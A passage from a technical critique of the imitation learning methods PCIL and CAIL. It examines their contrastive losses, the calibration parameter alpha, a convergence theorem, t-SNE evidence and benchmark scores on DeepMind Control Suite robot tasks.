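PCIL came close to the expert on every task except Hopper Hop. It learned from markedly fewer steps than the other methods on Quadruped Run, Cheetah Run, Finger Spin and both Hopper tasks. On the remaining five tasks, it performed similarly to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which did well on the easier ones, such as Walker Stand and Walker Walk. Every baseline reached expert performance on Pendulum Swingup, so that task is not useful for comparing the methods.

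The gains are largest where there was room to improve, which is encouraging, but three seeds are few for tasks on which results can vary widely between runs. The inputs were also short lists of numbers, for which representation is the smaller part of the problem. Wang and colleagues later tested PCIL on images. These results also don't show how PCIL compares with newer methods. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses state-based tasks from the same suite, with experts trained by DrQ-v2, but does not include PCIL among its six baselines.

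### Separating the encoder from the reward

PCIL changes both the encoder's loss and the reward formula. Huang and colleagues replaced each in turn on four tasks.

The alternative encoder loss was a simplified form of time-contrastive learning. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues developed the original method in *Time-Contrastive Networks* (2017) for learning from videos of people. They filmed the same scene from two viewpoints and trained an encoder to give similar vectors to simultaneous frames and dissimilar vectors to frames from different moments. Frames close together in time look alike, so to tell them apart the encoder has to represent what changed between them, such as the amount of liquid in a cup. For video from a single camera, the positive is a frame within 0.2 seconds of the anchor, and negatives are at least 0.4 seconds away. The robot's reward depends on how close the vector for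 its camera image is to the vector for the frame at the same point in the demonstration.

Huang and colleagues' version took a neighbouring transition as the positive and a randomly sampled one as the negative. It had no second viewpoint, and its similarity reward used a random expert sample instead of the one at the matching time. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how well the original method would perform.

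The alternative reward is log D − log(1 − D), where D is the output of a linear classifier trained on the vectors from PCIL's encoder. The classifier's gradient did not reach the encoder. Chirra and colleagues show that for an ideal discriminator, this reward, the log-odds, equals the logarithm of the ratio between expert and agent frequencies.

| Encoder loss | Reward | Finger Spin | Walker Run | Hopper Stand | Hopper Hop |
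|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIL | Similarity | 964.2 ± 24.2 | 778.4 ± 14.1 | 771.2 ± 142.1 | 43.2 ± 20.1 |
| Time-contrastive | Similarity | 975.2 ± 45.1 | 180.5 ± 11.4 | 2.0 ± 1.2 | 6.8 ± 0.2 |
| PCIL | GAIL-like | 2.5 ± 2.4 | 18.5 ± 6.5 | 1.2 ± 1.8 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| Time-contrastive | GAIL-like | 35.4 ± 19.2 | 19.8 ± 4.2 | 1.5 ± 0.3 | 17.3 ± 4.6 |

The scores are mean final returns with standard deviations. With the similarity reward, PCIL's encoder did far better than the time-contrastive encoder on Walker Run and Hopper Stand. The time-contrastive encoder did just as well on Finger Spin, although it was not trained to distinguish expert from agent. Huang and colleagues attribute its failures on other tasks to this lack of training, which seems reasonable, but the Finger Spin result shows that some tasks don't require it.

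The collapse with the GAIL-like reward is harder to explain. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that PCIL's encoder organises its vectors by distance, so the reward should be based on distance too. But the similarity reward is a weighted sum of the vector's components, and so are the log-odds of a linear classifier, apart from an added constant. If the classifier's weights pointed in the direction of the average expert vector, the two rewards would differ only in scale and by a constant, so they would rank all transitions identically. The constant should matter little when every episode has the same length.

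So the drop from 964 to 2.5 on Finger Spin must have a more specific cause. The classifier may have found a different direction that separates the classes but ranks agent transitions badly, or its reward may have been too large or too uneven for the critic to learn from. Huang and colleagues did not separate these possibilities. The GAIL-like reward can work with another discriminator, since Discriminator-Actor-Critic performed about as well as PCIL on Walker Run, where the linear classifier scored 18.5. This combination of reward and classifier failed, but the table is weak evidence against GAIL-like rewards in general.

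The ablation also leaves open whether a contrastive loss and an ordinary discriminator loss could train one encoder together. Huang and colleagues cite it as evidence that combining the two objectives works badly, but they describe its classifier as a separately trained linear layer, not as a second source of gradients for the encoder.

### What the t-SNE plots can show

Huang and colleagues also compared PCIL's vectors with those in the last hidden layer of Discriminator-Actor-Critic's discriminator. They plotted the vectors for 128 expert and 256 agent transitions with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. In PCIL's plots, the expert transitions form a cluster, and agent transitions with a higher true reward tend to lie closer to it. In the discriminator's plots, the expert transitions are scattered, and distance from them has little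 relation to the true reward.

The cluster is unsurprising, because PCIL's loss explicitly pulls expert transitions together and the other discriminator's loss does not. The relation between distance and true reward would be more informative, since neither method has access to the true reward, but t-SNE is a poor tool for judging distance. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) show in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* that distances between well-separated clusters in a t-SNE plot may mean nothing, and that the plot can change greatly with perplexity, which is roughly the assumed number of neighbours per point.

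Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with strongly separated clusters and data with arbitrarily weak ones can produce exactly the same plot, because adding the same amount to every squared distance between points does not change the output. They also made two real clusters disappear from a plot by adding a single point at the centre of the data. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* that t-SNE is suitable for identifying neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for comparing distances between points or how well classes separate.

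The plots thus fairly support the claim that PCIL groups expert transitions, but give much weaker support to the claim that distance tracks quality. A correlation between PCIL's reward and the true reward, calculated from the original vectors, would have tested the second claim without a plot.

### How PCIL uses the replay buffer

Wang and colleagues write in the CAIL paper that PCIL "fails to leverage samples in the replay buffer". Taken literally, this is wrong, because half of every batch that trains PCIL's encoder comes from the buffer. A narrower criticism is accurate. PCIL never uses agent transitions as anchors or positives, so no term in the loss compares one agent transition with another. The encoder can learn the difference between an agent state that is nearly a success and one that is a fall only by comparing each with expert data.

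Wang and colleagues also criticize PCIL for not accounting for the agent's improvement, and they are right. PCIL treats every agent transition as a negative, whether it comes from the first random policy or from one that has mastered the task. A low temperature makes this worse because it concentrates the loss on the negatives closest to the expert, which late in training are likely to be the agent's best transitions.

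The damage may still be limited. Suppose 64 of the 128 negatives are indistinguishable from expert transitions, and the encoder gives them the same similarity to the anchor as the positive. The other 64 are so far from the anchor that they contribute almost nothing to the loss. The positive then has a probability of 1/65, and the loss cannot fall below log 65, or 4.17. The gradient pulls the positive toward the anchor with weight 64/65 and pushes each of the 64 expert-like negatives away with weight 1/65, so on average the pull and push on expert-like transitions cancel. In this idealised case, the mislabelled negatives weaken the training signal without reversing it, and the encoder can still keep poor transitions far from the anchor.

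Huang and colleagues describe PCIL's principle as treating samples from the same policy as positives and samples from all other policies as negatives. The principle would allow a richer use of the buffer, but they apply it only with the expert as the anchor. For future work, they suggest also anchoring on the agent's policies at different stages of training.

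## The CAIL training objective, step by step

CAIL, which Wang and colleagues designed for agents that learn from images, uses agent states as anchors and treats each as partly expert, whereas PCIL never compares one agent transition with another. CAIL's demonstrations contain images but no actions, so its discriminator and contrastive losses use only visual states.

One image encoder feeds three small networks, called heads. The first head turns the encoder's vector into the discriminator's output D, and the other two each produce the vectors for one contrastive loss. The first head's loss, L_dis, is the negative of GAIL's objective V, so training minimises L_dis.

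In CAIL, the policy earns the usual GAIL reward, and the contrastive losses can change that reward only by changing the encoder that D depends on. This differs from PCIL, where the reward is itself a similarity between vectors.

### Comparing agent states with one another

CAIL's first contrastive loss applies the SimCLR recipe to the replay buffer. The algorithm draws N agent states and makes two views of each, usually by randomly shifting the image. The loss pulls the two views of a state together and pushes each away from the 2N − 2 views of the other agent states. With N = 128, each view has 254 negatives. If the encoder makes a view equally similar to all 255 other views, the loss is log 255, or 5.54.

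A state just before a fall and a state in a steady walk are negatives for each other even if they look almost the same, so the encoder has to find a feature that separates them. The discriminator's loss alone does not train the encoder to do this, because both states have the label "agent".

The loss also pushes apart some states that should stay close together. A walking robot repeats nearly the same posture in every stride, but two frames from different strides count as negatives. Such pairs should be rare when the buffer is full of varied early failures. They become more common once the agent settles into a regular gait, which is also when the buffer contains the most useful behaviour.

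### Grouping the expert states

The second loss contrasts expert states with agent states. Wang and colleagues expect expert states to follow regular patterns and an agent's mistakes to differ from one another, so they start from a supervised contrastive loss in which each expert state is an anchor. CAIL makes one view of each of N expert states, so each anchor has the other N − 1 expert views as positives and the 2N agent views as negatives.

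(The printed formula has a surplus minus sign, because the InfoNCE term already includes one. Minimising it as printed would push expert states apart.)

This is close to PCIL's loss. One difference is that the other expert states also appear in the denominator of the softmax, where they compete with the positive.

The complete CAIL objective replaces this loss with a calibrated version whose anchors are agent states. Wang and colleagues use the expert-anchored loss only in a variant without calibration. Complete CAIL therefore has no term that directly compares two expert states. Expert states may still end up close together, because an agent state that attracts several of them draws them toward the same point, and the discriminator's loss puts them all on the same side of a boundary. Comparing complete CAIL with the uncalibrated variant tests two changes at once, since the two differ in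 which states serve as anchors and in how the loss labels agent states.

### Treating an agent state as partly expert

Like PCIL, the expert-anchored loss treats every agent state as the opposite of expert behaviour. Wang and colleagues argue that this becomes unfair as the agent improves and may make training unstable. They suggest that some agent states from late in training could be better examples than the expert's.

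Nothing in the buffer marks which states those are. CAIL instead assumes that each agent state is high-quality, like an expert state, with probability α and low-quality with probability 1 − α. It computes a loss for each case:

- **If the anchor is high-quality**, its positives are its own other view and all N expert states. The loss is the supervised contrastive loss, L_sup, averaged over these N + 1 positives.
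- **If the anchor is low-quality**, its only positive is its own other view. The loss is InfoNCE, L_NCE, and the expert states join the other agent views as negatives.

The calibrated loss is the weighted average of the two, again averaged over agent anchors:

L_cal = α × L_sup + (1 − α) × L_NCE

CAIL does not sort the states or draw a random label for each. Every agent state contributes to both parts, with the same α.

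The smallest useful batch has N = 2, which gives an agent anchor five candidates: its other view, two expert states, and two views of the other agent state. In this example, the temperature τ is 0.5 and the table lists the similarities s. Each candidate's share is its exp(s/τ) divided by the total for all five, which is 14.58.

| Candidate | Similarity | exp(s/τ) | Share | −log(share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
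| Anchor's other view | 0.9 | 6.05 | 41.5% | 0.88 |
| First expert state | 0.6 | 3.32 | 22.8% | 1.48 |
| Second expert state | 0.4 | 2.23 | 15.3% | 1.88 |
| Each view of the other agent state | 0.2 | 1.49 | 10.2% | 2.28 |

The InfoNCE part uses only the other view and equals 0.88. The supervised part averages the first three rows and equals 1.41. At α = 0.3, the calibrated loss is 0.3 × 1.41 + 0.7 × 0.88, or about 1.04.

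The loss applies the mixture assumption to the anchor but not to the other agent states. If a share α of agent states were expert-like, an expert-like anchor should have about that share of the other agent states as positives, but CAIL treats all of them as negatives. At α = 0.5, the assumption implies that both states are expert-like in a quarter of all pairs of agent states, yet the loss pushes them apart.

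### The full objective and the algorithm

Adding the three losses gives the full objective:

L = L_dis + λ₁ × L_agent + λ₂ × L_cal

L_agent is the SimCLR-style loss on agent states. Wang and colleagues set both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to 1, but terms with equal weights can still differ in influence. If N = 128, the encoder gives all pairs the same similarity, and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, then L_agent is 5.54, L_cal is 5.95 and L_dis is 1.39, so the discriminator's own loss is about a ninth of the total. Gradient sizes matter more than these values, but the example is a reason not to treat the contrastive terms as small corrections to GAIL.

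Training repeats the following steps:

1. The policy acts for an episode, and the algorithm adds its transitions to the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm samples agent states from the buffer and expert states from the demonstrations.
3. It makes two views of each agent state and one of each expert state.
4. The encoder and its heads take a gradient step on the full objective.
5. The policy and two critics train off-policy on the discriminator's reward. To limit overestimation, the algorithm uses the lower of the two critics' estimates.

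The policy's gradient does not update the encoder. The reinforcement-learning algorithm is a form of DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy and adds random noise to its actions for exploration.

During training, α rises linearly from 0.3 to 0.5. These two endpoints are assumptions about the quality of the agent's states, although Wang and colleagues say that with this schedule the method needs no prior information about that quality. The schedule depends only on elapsed training, so α rises at the same rate even if the agent has learned nothing.

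The final α of 0.5 is easier to defend than the initial 0.3. If the fraction of expert-like states that the policy produces rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the buffer keeps every state, the fraction in the buffer rises from 0 to 0.5, because the early failures stay in it. This matches the final α but not the initial one, which treats nearly a third of an untrained agent's states as expert-like.

### When the loss attracts an agent state to an expert state

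Counting an expert state as a positive with probability α might seem to mean that the loss always pulls it somewhat toward the agent state. In fact the loss often pushes the two apart. The two parts of the calibrated loss have the same denominator, so they combine into one expression:

L_cal = log Σ exp(s_j/τ) − Σ w_j s_j/τ

Here s_j is the anchor's similarity to candidate j, and both sums run over all candidates. The weights w_j add up to 1:

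- For the anchor's other view, w = 1 − α + α/(N + 1).
- For each expert state, w = α/(N + 1).
- For each view of another agent state, w = 0.

This is the ordinary loss of a classifier with soft labels. Differentiating it with respect to one similarity gives

∂L_cal/∂s_j = (P_j − w_j)/τ

where P_j is the candidate's softmax share. A gradient step raises the similarity when the share is below its target w_j and lowers it when the share is above. The loss therefore attracts an agent state to an expert state only if

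P_expert < α/(N + 1)

The same result follows from the gradient in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, where a positive's coefficient is its share minus one over the number of positives. CAIL has N + 1 positives and multiplies the second term by α. (Strictly, the condition describes the direct effect of one pair. Other pairs can still move the same two vectors the other way.)

The next table applies the condition to the worked example. The column for α = 1 shows the supervised part alone.

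| Candidate | Share | Target at α = 0.3 | Target at α = 0.5 | Target at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor's other view | 41.5% | 80%, attracts | 66.7%, attracts | 33.3%, repels |
| First expert state | 22.8% | 10%, repels | 16.7%, repels | 33.3%, attracts |
| Second expert state | 15.3% | 10%, repels | 16.7%, attracts | 33.3%, attracts |
| Each view of the other agent state | 10.2% | 0%, repels | 0%, repels | 0%, repels |

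At α = 0.3, the loss repels both expert states. At α = 0.5, it attracts the one less similar to the anchor and still repels the more similar one.

The last column shows that a positive can be repelled even without calibration. *Tuned Contrastive Learning* (Animesh and Chandraker, 2023) describes this as a general flaw of the supervised contrastive loss. Each positive appears in the numerator of its own term but in the denominators of all the others, so the loss partly treats it as a negative. The paper adds a term to the denominator that weakens this effect. In its image classification tests, accuracy rose only from 79.1% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 85.9% to 86.7% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, so the flaw seems to have little effect on accuracy there. It could matter more in CAIL, where multiplying by α lowers the point at which attraction turns into repulsion.

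*Supervised Contrastive Learning* also tested a loss that averages the positives' shares before taking the logarithm. This loss would avoid the problem in the uncalibrated loss because it never repels a positive. It compares a positive's share of all candidates with its share of the positives alone, and the second share is never smaller than the first. However, its accuracy on ImageNet was 67.4%, compared with 78.7% for the version that CAIL uses.

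### Where the schedule crosses the threshold

For larger batches, consider an encoder that gives all candidates the same similarity to the anchor. There are N expert states and 2N − 1 agent views besides the anchor, so each candidate has a share of 1/(3N − 1). The loss attracts the expert states if

α > (N + 1)/(3N − 1)

The threshold is 0.6 for N = 2 and 0.337 for N = 128, and it approaches 1/3 as the batch grows. With N = 128, the schedule from 0.3 to 0.5 starts just below the threshold and crosses it a little under a fifth of the way through training. Before that point, the calibrated loss pushes agent states away from expert states, as an uncalibrated loss would, and afterwards it pulls them together.

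In practice, the similarities are not equal, and the threshold depends on them. If the encoder matches views well enough that the anchor's other view has half of the total share, and the remaining candidates split the other half evenly, the threshold falls to about 1/6 and the loss attracts expert states from the start. The threshold is higher if the expert states are much more similar to the anchor than other agent states are.

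Together, the expert states have a target share of αN/(N + 1), which is nearly α in a large batch. When their share is below this target, the loss pulls the agent state toward them on average, and when it is above, the loss pushes the agent state away. So α effectively sets how similar agent states should be to expert states.

The set point also determines how far apart agent and expert states should stay. If the other agent states are too dissimilar to matter, a batch with N = 128 and a temperature of 0.1 reaches its targets at α = 0.3 when the anchor's similarity to its other view exceeds its similarity to each expert state by 0.57. At α = 0.5, this preferred gap is 0.49. Calibration therefore never pushes the encoder to merge agent and expert states, and it changes the gap by only 0.08 over the whole schedule. The preferred gaps grow in proportion to the temperature.

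### The conflict with the discriminator's loss

The discriminator's loss labels every agent state "not expert" throughout training. CAIL calibrates only the contrastive loss, so the two losses give their shared encoder different labels for the same state. Once the calibrated loss starts to pull agent states toward expert states, the two losses can push the encoder in opposite directions.

This conflict could be useful. Late in training, a good agent's states may differ from the expert's only in incidental ways, such as lighting, and a discriminator trained to tell them apart has to rely on those differences. A loss that pulls the two groups together makes it harder for the encoder to represent the differences, so the discriminator may then give a good agent state the high reward it should get.

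The loss uses the same target, α, for good and bad states, which is a problem. Suppose α is 0.4. If the robot has fallen over in the anchor state, the expert states together might have a 5% share. This is below the target, so the loss pulls the fallen state toward the expert. If the anchor closely resembles expert behaviour, the expert states might have a 60% share, and the loss pushes the anchor away. The calibrated loss thus tends to even out differences in how expert-like the agent's states are, but a useful reward should reflect those differences.

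A state-specific probability would avoid this. If a fraction α of the agent's states came from the expert's distribution q, and p is the agent's distribution as a whole, the probability that a particular state x is one of them is

α × q(x)/p(x)

The correct probability is 0 for a state that the expert never visits. With α = 0.3, it is 0.6 for a state that the expert visits twice as often as the agent. CAIL assigns 0.3 to both, which is correct only on average. An ideal discriminator already provides the missing ratio q/p, which equals D/(1 − D). But using it would carry the discriminator's errors into the contrastive loss. For example, a discriminator that has found an irrelevant feature would assign nearly every agent state a probability of zero.

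The separate heads reduce the conflict. The encoder could use one part of its vector to represent whether a state came from the expert and another part to represent the robot's posture. The discriminator's head could then use the first part, while the head for the calibrated loss used the second. Both losses would be low, but the calibrated loss would no longer keep the discriminator from using the irrelevant feature. Whether calibration helps therefore depends on how much the heads rely on the same features, which the loss does not determine.

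### Other uses of the mixture assumption

The idea that agent data contain some expert-like examples predates CAIL. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, applied it to the discriminator's own loss. They argued that treating agent data as negative makes sense early in training, but that an improving agent eventually forces the discriminator to rely on irrelevant features. They wanted the discriminator to separate success from failure, with demonstrations as examples of success and the replay buffer as an unlabelled mixture of both.

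Their correction needs no label for any single state. Let η be the fraction of successes in the buffer. The discriminator's average loss on real failures, if it should label them "failure", follows from two averages that one can measure:

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on the buffer − η × loss on demonstrations

All three losses use the label "failure". If η is 0.3 and the average loss is 0.95 on the buffer and 2.0 on the demonstrations, then the right side is 0.95 − 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.35. Dividing by 1 − η = 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.5 on the failures. A flexible network can overfit until the right side becomes negative, which is impossible for a real loss of this kind, so Xu and Denil stop the estimate from falling below a set limit.

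This handles the mixture more consistently than CAIL does, because the correction removes expert-like states' contribution to the "failure" side of the discriminator's loss. It still depends on a good value of η and on successes in the buffer resembling the demonstrations. Xu and Denil report that it outperformed a strengthened form of GAIL by a large margin on robotic manipulation from images. CAIL leaves the discriminator's loss unchanged and could in principle be combined with their correction.

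The CAIL paper supports its claim that an agent gains expertise over time by citing *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. The earlier paper uses α for a different mixture. The demonstrations there varied in quality, and α was the fraction of them that resembled the agent's current behaviour. Early in training, the poor demonstrations match the agent, which leaves the good ones as its target. This supports the general point that the agent's position relative to the demonstrations changes, but it doesn't show what fraction of a replay buffer is expert-like, or that the fraction lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

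### What the convergence theorem leaves out

Wang and colleagues present a theorem that CAIL training can converge with respect to the policy regardless of the encoder, and that it reaches the convergence point when the agent's distribution of visual states equals the expert's. They reason that the contrastive terms constrain only the encoder, so the policy's optimum is the same as in GAIL.

The objective printed in the theorem needs two corrections. First, it subtracts the agent's term, the average of log(1 − D), where GAIL adds it. With the minus sign, the discriminator's head could raise the objective without limit by giving every state an output close to 1. Second, it has the encoder and policy minimise the objective while the head maximises it, but in the algorithm the encoder and head are trained together to separate expert from agent. An encoder that minimised GAIL's objective would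 instead learn to make the two sources indistinguishable.

With both points corrected, hold the encoder f fixed and train the head to its optimum. The head receives only encoded vectors, so GAIL's derivation applies to their distributions, which we can call p_f for the agent and q_f for the expert. The quantity that the policy lowers becomes

V = KL(p_f, m) + KL(q_f, m) − log 4

where m is the even mixture of p_f and q_f. V reaches its minimum when p_f = q_f. If the agent's states have the same distribution as the expert's, so do the encoded vectors, and the theorem is correct in that direction. But a guarantee of imitation needs the converse, that matching vectors imply matching states, and this is false for some encoders.

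The theorem can't hold for every encoder. The simplest counterexample is a constant encoder, which maps every image to the same vector, so p_f and q_f are identical for every policy. The best possible head then outputs 1/2 everywhere, and every state earns a reward of log 2, or 0.69. With episodes of fixed length, a policy that leaves the robot lying on the floor earns the same return as one that copies the expert, so both are optimal.

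Less extreme encoders fail in the same way. Suppose an encoder represents a robot's posture but discards its direction of motion. An agent that walks backwards through the expert's postures, spending the same time in each, would match the expert's distribution of vectors and reach the minimum. Training the head or policy further would not help, because the encoder has removed the information that distinguishes the two behaviours.

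Li, Chang and colleagues (2017) include the missing condition in their work on GANs, *MMD GAN*, which also compares real and generated data after passing both through a learned encoder. They require the encoder to be injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same vector, so that the distance is zero only when the original distributions match. They encourage this by training a second network to reconstruct the input from the vector. They also found that training could succeed without the reconstruction loss, so an encoder that isn't injective may still work in practice.

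Imitation needs a weaker condition, because an encoder can safely discard details that have no bearing on the task. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, assume that the vector z is a sufficient statistic: it contains as much information about the environment's true state as the whole history of images and actions. They also assume that expert and agent act in the same environment. If the true reward depends only on a state and the one that follows it, then

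|expert's return − agent's return| ≤ 2R/(1 − γ) × TV

R is the largest absolute reward in one step, γ is the discount factor, and TV is the total variation distance between the expert's and agent's distributions of pairs of consecutive vectors. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible discounted return is 100. A distance of 0.01 then guarantees that the agent's expected return is within 2 of the expert's.

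If the reward also depends on the action, the bound has an extra term for differences in the actions that the expert and agent use to make the same transition. Giammarino and colleagues point out that this term can't be computed from videos that don't show the expert's actions.

A constant encoder violates their first assumption because its output contains no information about the state. The counterexample therefore doesn't apply to their result, but their guarantee depends on the quality of the encoder. CAIL's theorem is stated to hold for any encoder. If that were true, the contrastive losses would not affect whether the policy's optimum is correct.

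The best theoretical argument for the contrastive losses may be that they help prevent the encoder from discarding information. With a constant encoder, L_agent equals its value for pure guessing, which is 5.54 when N = 128, and training can lower it only by giving different states different vectors. This makes complete collapse unlikely, but it does not ensure that the encoder keeps everything relevant to the task. A low contrastive loss therefore does not prove that the encoder meets the condition of Giammarino and colleagues.

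Even with a suitable encoder, the theorem describes only the optimum, not how training reaches it. CAIL updates the encoder at every round, which changes the reward while the policy and critics are learning from it. The theorem also assumes that agent samples come from the current policy, but CAIL, like PCIL, draws them from the replay buffer. Wang and colleagues say that better representations make training faster and more stable, but their evidence for this comes from experiments, not the theorem.

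## What the CAIL experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested CAIL on nine simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with camera images as the only input. They ran each method with five random seeds and measured its score after 500,000 and 1 million steps. The highest possible score is 1,000, as in the PCIL experiments, and the demonstrations came from a public dataset. CAIL had five competitors:

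- **Plain GAIL** trains the discriminator and the policy as two separate networks.
- **Shared-encoder GAIL** gives both networks the same image encoder. Cohen, Amos and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Pixel Observations for Continuous Control* (2021), proposed this design. They reported expert-level performance on visual tasks from the same suite with their adversarial and optimal-transport methods.
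- **PCIL** had only been through tests on physical states when Huang and colleagues published it.
- **Behavioural cloning** receives the expert's actions, which the adversarial methods do not.
- **PatchAIL**, a method from 2023, has a discriminator that judges small regions of the image separately. The main text of the CAIL paper compares it with CAIL only on training time.

### Scores at 500,000 and 1 million steps

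Each pair of numbers below gives the mean scores at 500,000 and 1 million steps. Cloning does not interact with the environment, so it has one score. Uncalibrated CAIL uses the expert-anchored contrastive loss instead of the calibrated one.

| Task | Plain GAIL | Shared-encoder GAIL | PCIL | Uncalibrated CAIL | CAIL | Cloning | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 186 / 199 | 734 / 801 | 296 / 67 | 790 / 687 | 838 / 837 | 521 | 859 |
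| Finger Spin | 0 / 0 | 303 / 407 | 408 / 534 | 460 / 704 | 642 / 785 | 284 | 976 |
| Cheetah Run | 69 / 84 | 514 / 624 | 461 / 662 | 497 / 689 | 538 / 725 | 185 | 890 |
| Hopper Hop | 10 / 0 | 8 / 121 | 38 / 158 | 51 / 184 | 73 / 182 | 109 | 318 |
| Hopper Stand | 5 / 5 | 270 / 747 | 451 / 733 | 290 / 754 | 541 / 777 | 386 | 976 |
| Walker Stand | 272 / 275 | 513 / 764 | 930 / 827 | 910 / 859 | 961 / 831 | 496 | 939 |
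| Walker Walk | 69 / 63 | 268 / 953 | 203 / 952 | 350 / 940 | 463 / 938 | 556 | 970 |
| Walker Run | 24 / 28 | 57 / 133 | 146 / 519 | 148 / 468 | 157 / 526 | 378 | 778 |
| Quadruped Run | 151 / 115 | 212 / 296 | 228 / 427 | 238 / 322 | 306 / 382 | 277 | 547 |
| Mean of the nine | 87 / 85 | 320 / 538 | 351 / 542 | 415 / 623 | 502 / 665 | 355 | 806 |

At 500,000 steps, CAIL beat the other adversarial methods in the table on every task. Behavioural cloning did better than CAIL on Hopper Hop, Walker Walk and Walker Run (378 to 157 on the last), although Wang and colleagues describe CAIL as the best method on all nine tasks. Cloning has the advantage of training on the expert's actions, but CAIL had overtaken it on every task by 1 million steps.

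CAIL's lead over the adversarial methods narrowed in the second half of training. At 1 million steps it had the highest score on five tasks. PCIL won Quadruped Run by 427 to 382, shared-encoder GAIL won Walker Walk by 15 points, and uncalibrated CAIL was ahead on Hopper Hop and Walker Stand. (The paper's count of seven wins out of nine combines the two versions of CAIL.)

The average also makes PCIL look weaker than it was on most tasks. PCIL trailed CAIL by an average of 123 points at 1 million steps, but about 70% of that gap came from Cartpole Swingup, where PCIL fell from 296 to 67. On the other eight tasks, PCIL averaged 602 and CAIL 643. PCIL scored 952 on Walker Walk, so its collapse on what Wang and colleagues call the simplest task may be due more to how they adapted it to images than to its loss.

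Many of the margins are small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper Stand at 500,000 steps, CAIL scored 541 with a standard deviation of 305, and PCIL scored 451 with a standard deviation of 199. If those deviations were calculated across the five seeds, CAIL's mean alone has a standard error of 136, which is larger than the 90-point difference.

(CAIL's apparent win over the expert on Walker Stand, 961 to 939, is probably a misprint. The experiments that introduced PatchAIL have nearly the same expert scores, but list 939 for Hopper Stand and 970 for Walker Stand.)

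### Calibration and the value of α

The calibrated version beat the uncalibrated one on all nine tasks at 500,000 steps, by 87 points on average. The difference on any single task is not convincing by itself, since even the largest, 251 points on Hopper Stand, comes with standard deviations of about 305 for both versions. But if the two versions were equally good, one or the other would win all nine comparisons in only 1 of 256 such experiments, so calibration probably does speed up early learning.

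The evidence for a better final score is much weaker. The calibrated version's average advantage at 1 million steps was 42 points, but the uncalibrated version was slightly ahead on three tasks. Cartpole Swingup contributed 40% of the total difference. The uncalibrated version scored 687 there with a standard deviation of 312, which is about what four runs near 840 and one complete failure would produce.

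Calibration may not be the only cause of the faster start, because the two versions also use different anchors. The main results have no row for α = 0, which would keep the agent anchors and remove only the calibration.

Wang and colleagues also varied α on Hopper Stand, Walker Stand, Walker Walk and Quadruped Run. They found CAIL fairly insensitive to its value, with the rising schedule usually best. This is unsurprising, because the schedule barely changes the separation between agent and expert states that minimizes the loss. The insensitivity makes the method easier to use but gives little support to the reasoning behind α. If α needed to match the true fraction of expert-like states, a poor choice should visibly hurt performance. The four tasks are also part of the main benchmark, so choosing the schedule on them gave the calibrated version a slight advantage.

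### The augmentation control

Augmentation can help without any contrastive loss, so Wang and colleagues added CAIL's random shifts to shared-encoder GAIL, which had no augmentation in the main results. They report that the shifts lowered its score by an average of 40.4% at 500,000 steps, excluding Walker Stand, while CAIL raised it by 47.2%. They conclude that calibrated contrastive learning with augmentation is better than augmentation alone.

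The 40.4% figure is an arithmetic error. It is the sum of the changes on the five tasks (−0.1%, +3.7%, −23.3%, −25.4% and +4.7%), which average −8.1%. The 47.2% figure for CAIL is a true average over the same five tasks. On Walker Stand, augmentation raised the score by 71.7%, and including that task makes the average change from augmentation +5.2%.

A second problem with this control is that Wang and colleagues seem to have reused five of its six augmented scores from the original PatchAIL experiments, where shared-encoder GAIL has identical scores and standard deviations. Those experiments also included Finger Spin, which the control omits. On that task, the augmented baseline scored 777 at 500,000 steps, well above CAIL's 642.

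The next table compares CAIL with the augmented baseline on the seven tasks that both sets of experiments include. The augmented scores come from the PatchAIL experiments and the other scores from the CAIL paper. Each pair gives the scores at 500,000 and 1 million steps.

| Task | Shared-encoder GAIL, no augmentation | Shared-encoder GAIL, augmented | CAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 734 / 801 | 729 / 844 | 838 / 837 |
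| Cheetah Run | 514 / 624 | 533 / 646 | 538 / 725 |
| Finger Spin | 303 / 407 | 777 / 826 | 642 / 785 |
| Hopper Stand | 270 / 747 | 206 / 676 | 541 / 777 |
| Walker Stand | 513 / 764 | 881 / 886 | 961 / 831 |
| Walker Walk | 268 / 953 | 200 / 952 | 463 / 938 |
| Quadruped Run | 212 / 296 | 220 / 331 | 306 / 382 |
| Mean of the seven | 402 / 656 | 507 / 737 | 613 / 754 |

Against the augmented baseline, CAIL's average lead at 500,000 steps falls from 211 points to 106. At 1 million steps it falls from 98 points to 16, and the baseline is ahead on four of the seven tasks. Augmentation may not explain the whole change, because the PatchAIL experiments also used a gradient penalty and a different reward formula, the log-odds. Still, a well-tuned version of GAIL without a contrastive loss reached nearly the same final scores, so CAIL's remaining advantage is mostly faster learning.

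Wang and colleagues also tried four kinds of augmentation on Hopper Stand. This is the better control, because both methods receive the same alterations:

| Augmentation | Shared-encoder GAIL | CAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 602 ± 163 | not applicable |
| Random shift | 676 ± 130 | 777 ± 42 |
| Random crop | 649 ± 208 | 755 ± 71 |
| Random cutout (hides part of the image) | 530 ± 260 | 691 ± 92 |
| Random mixture of alterations | 524 ± 165 | 549 ± 115 |

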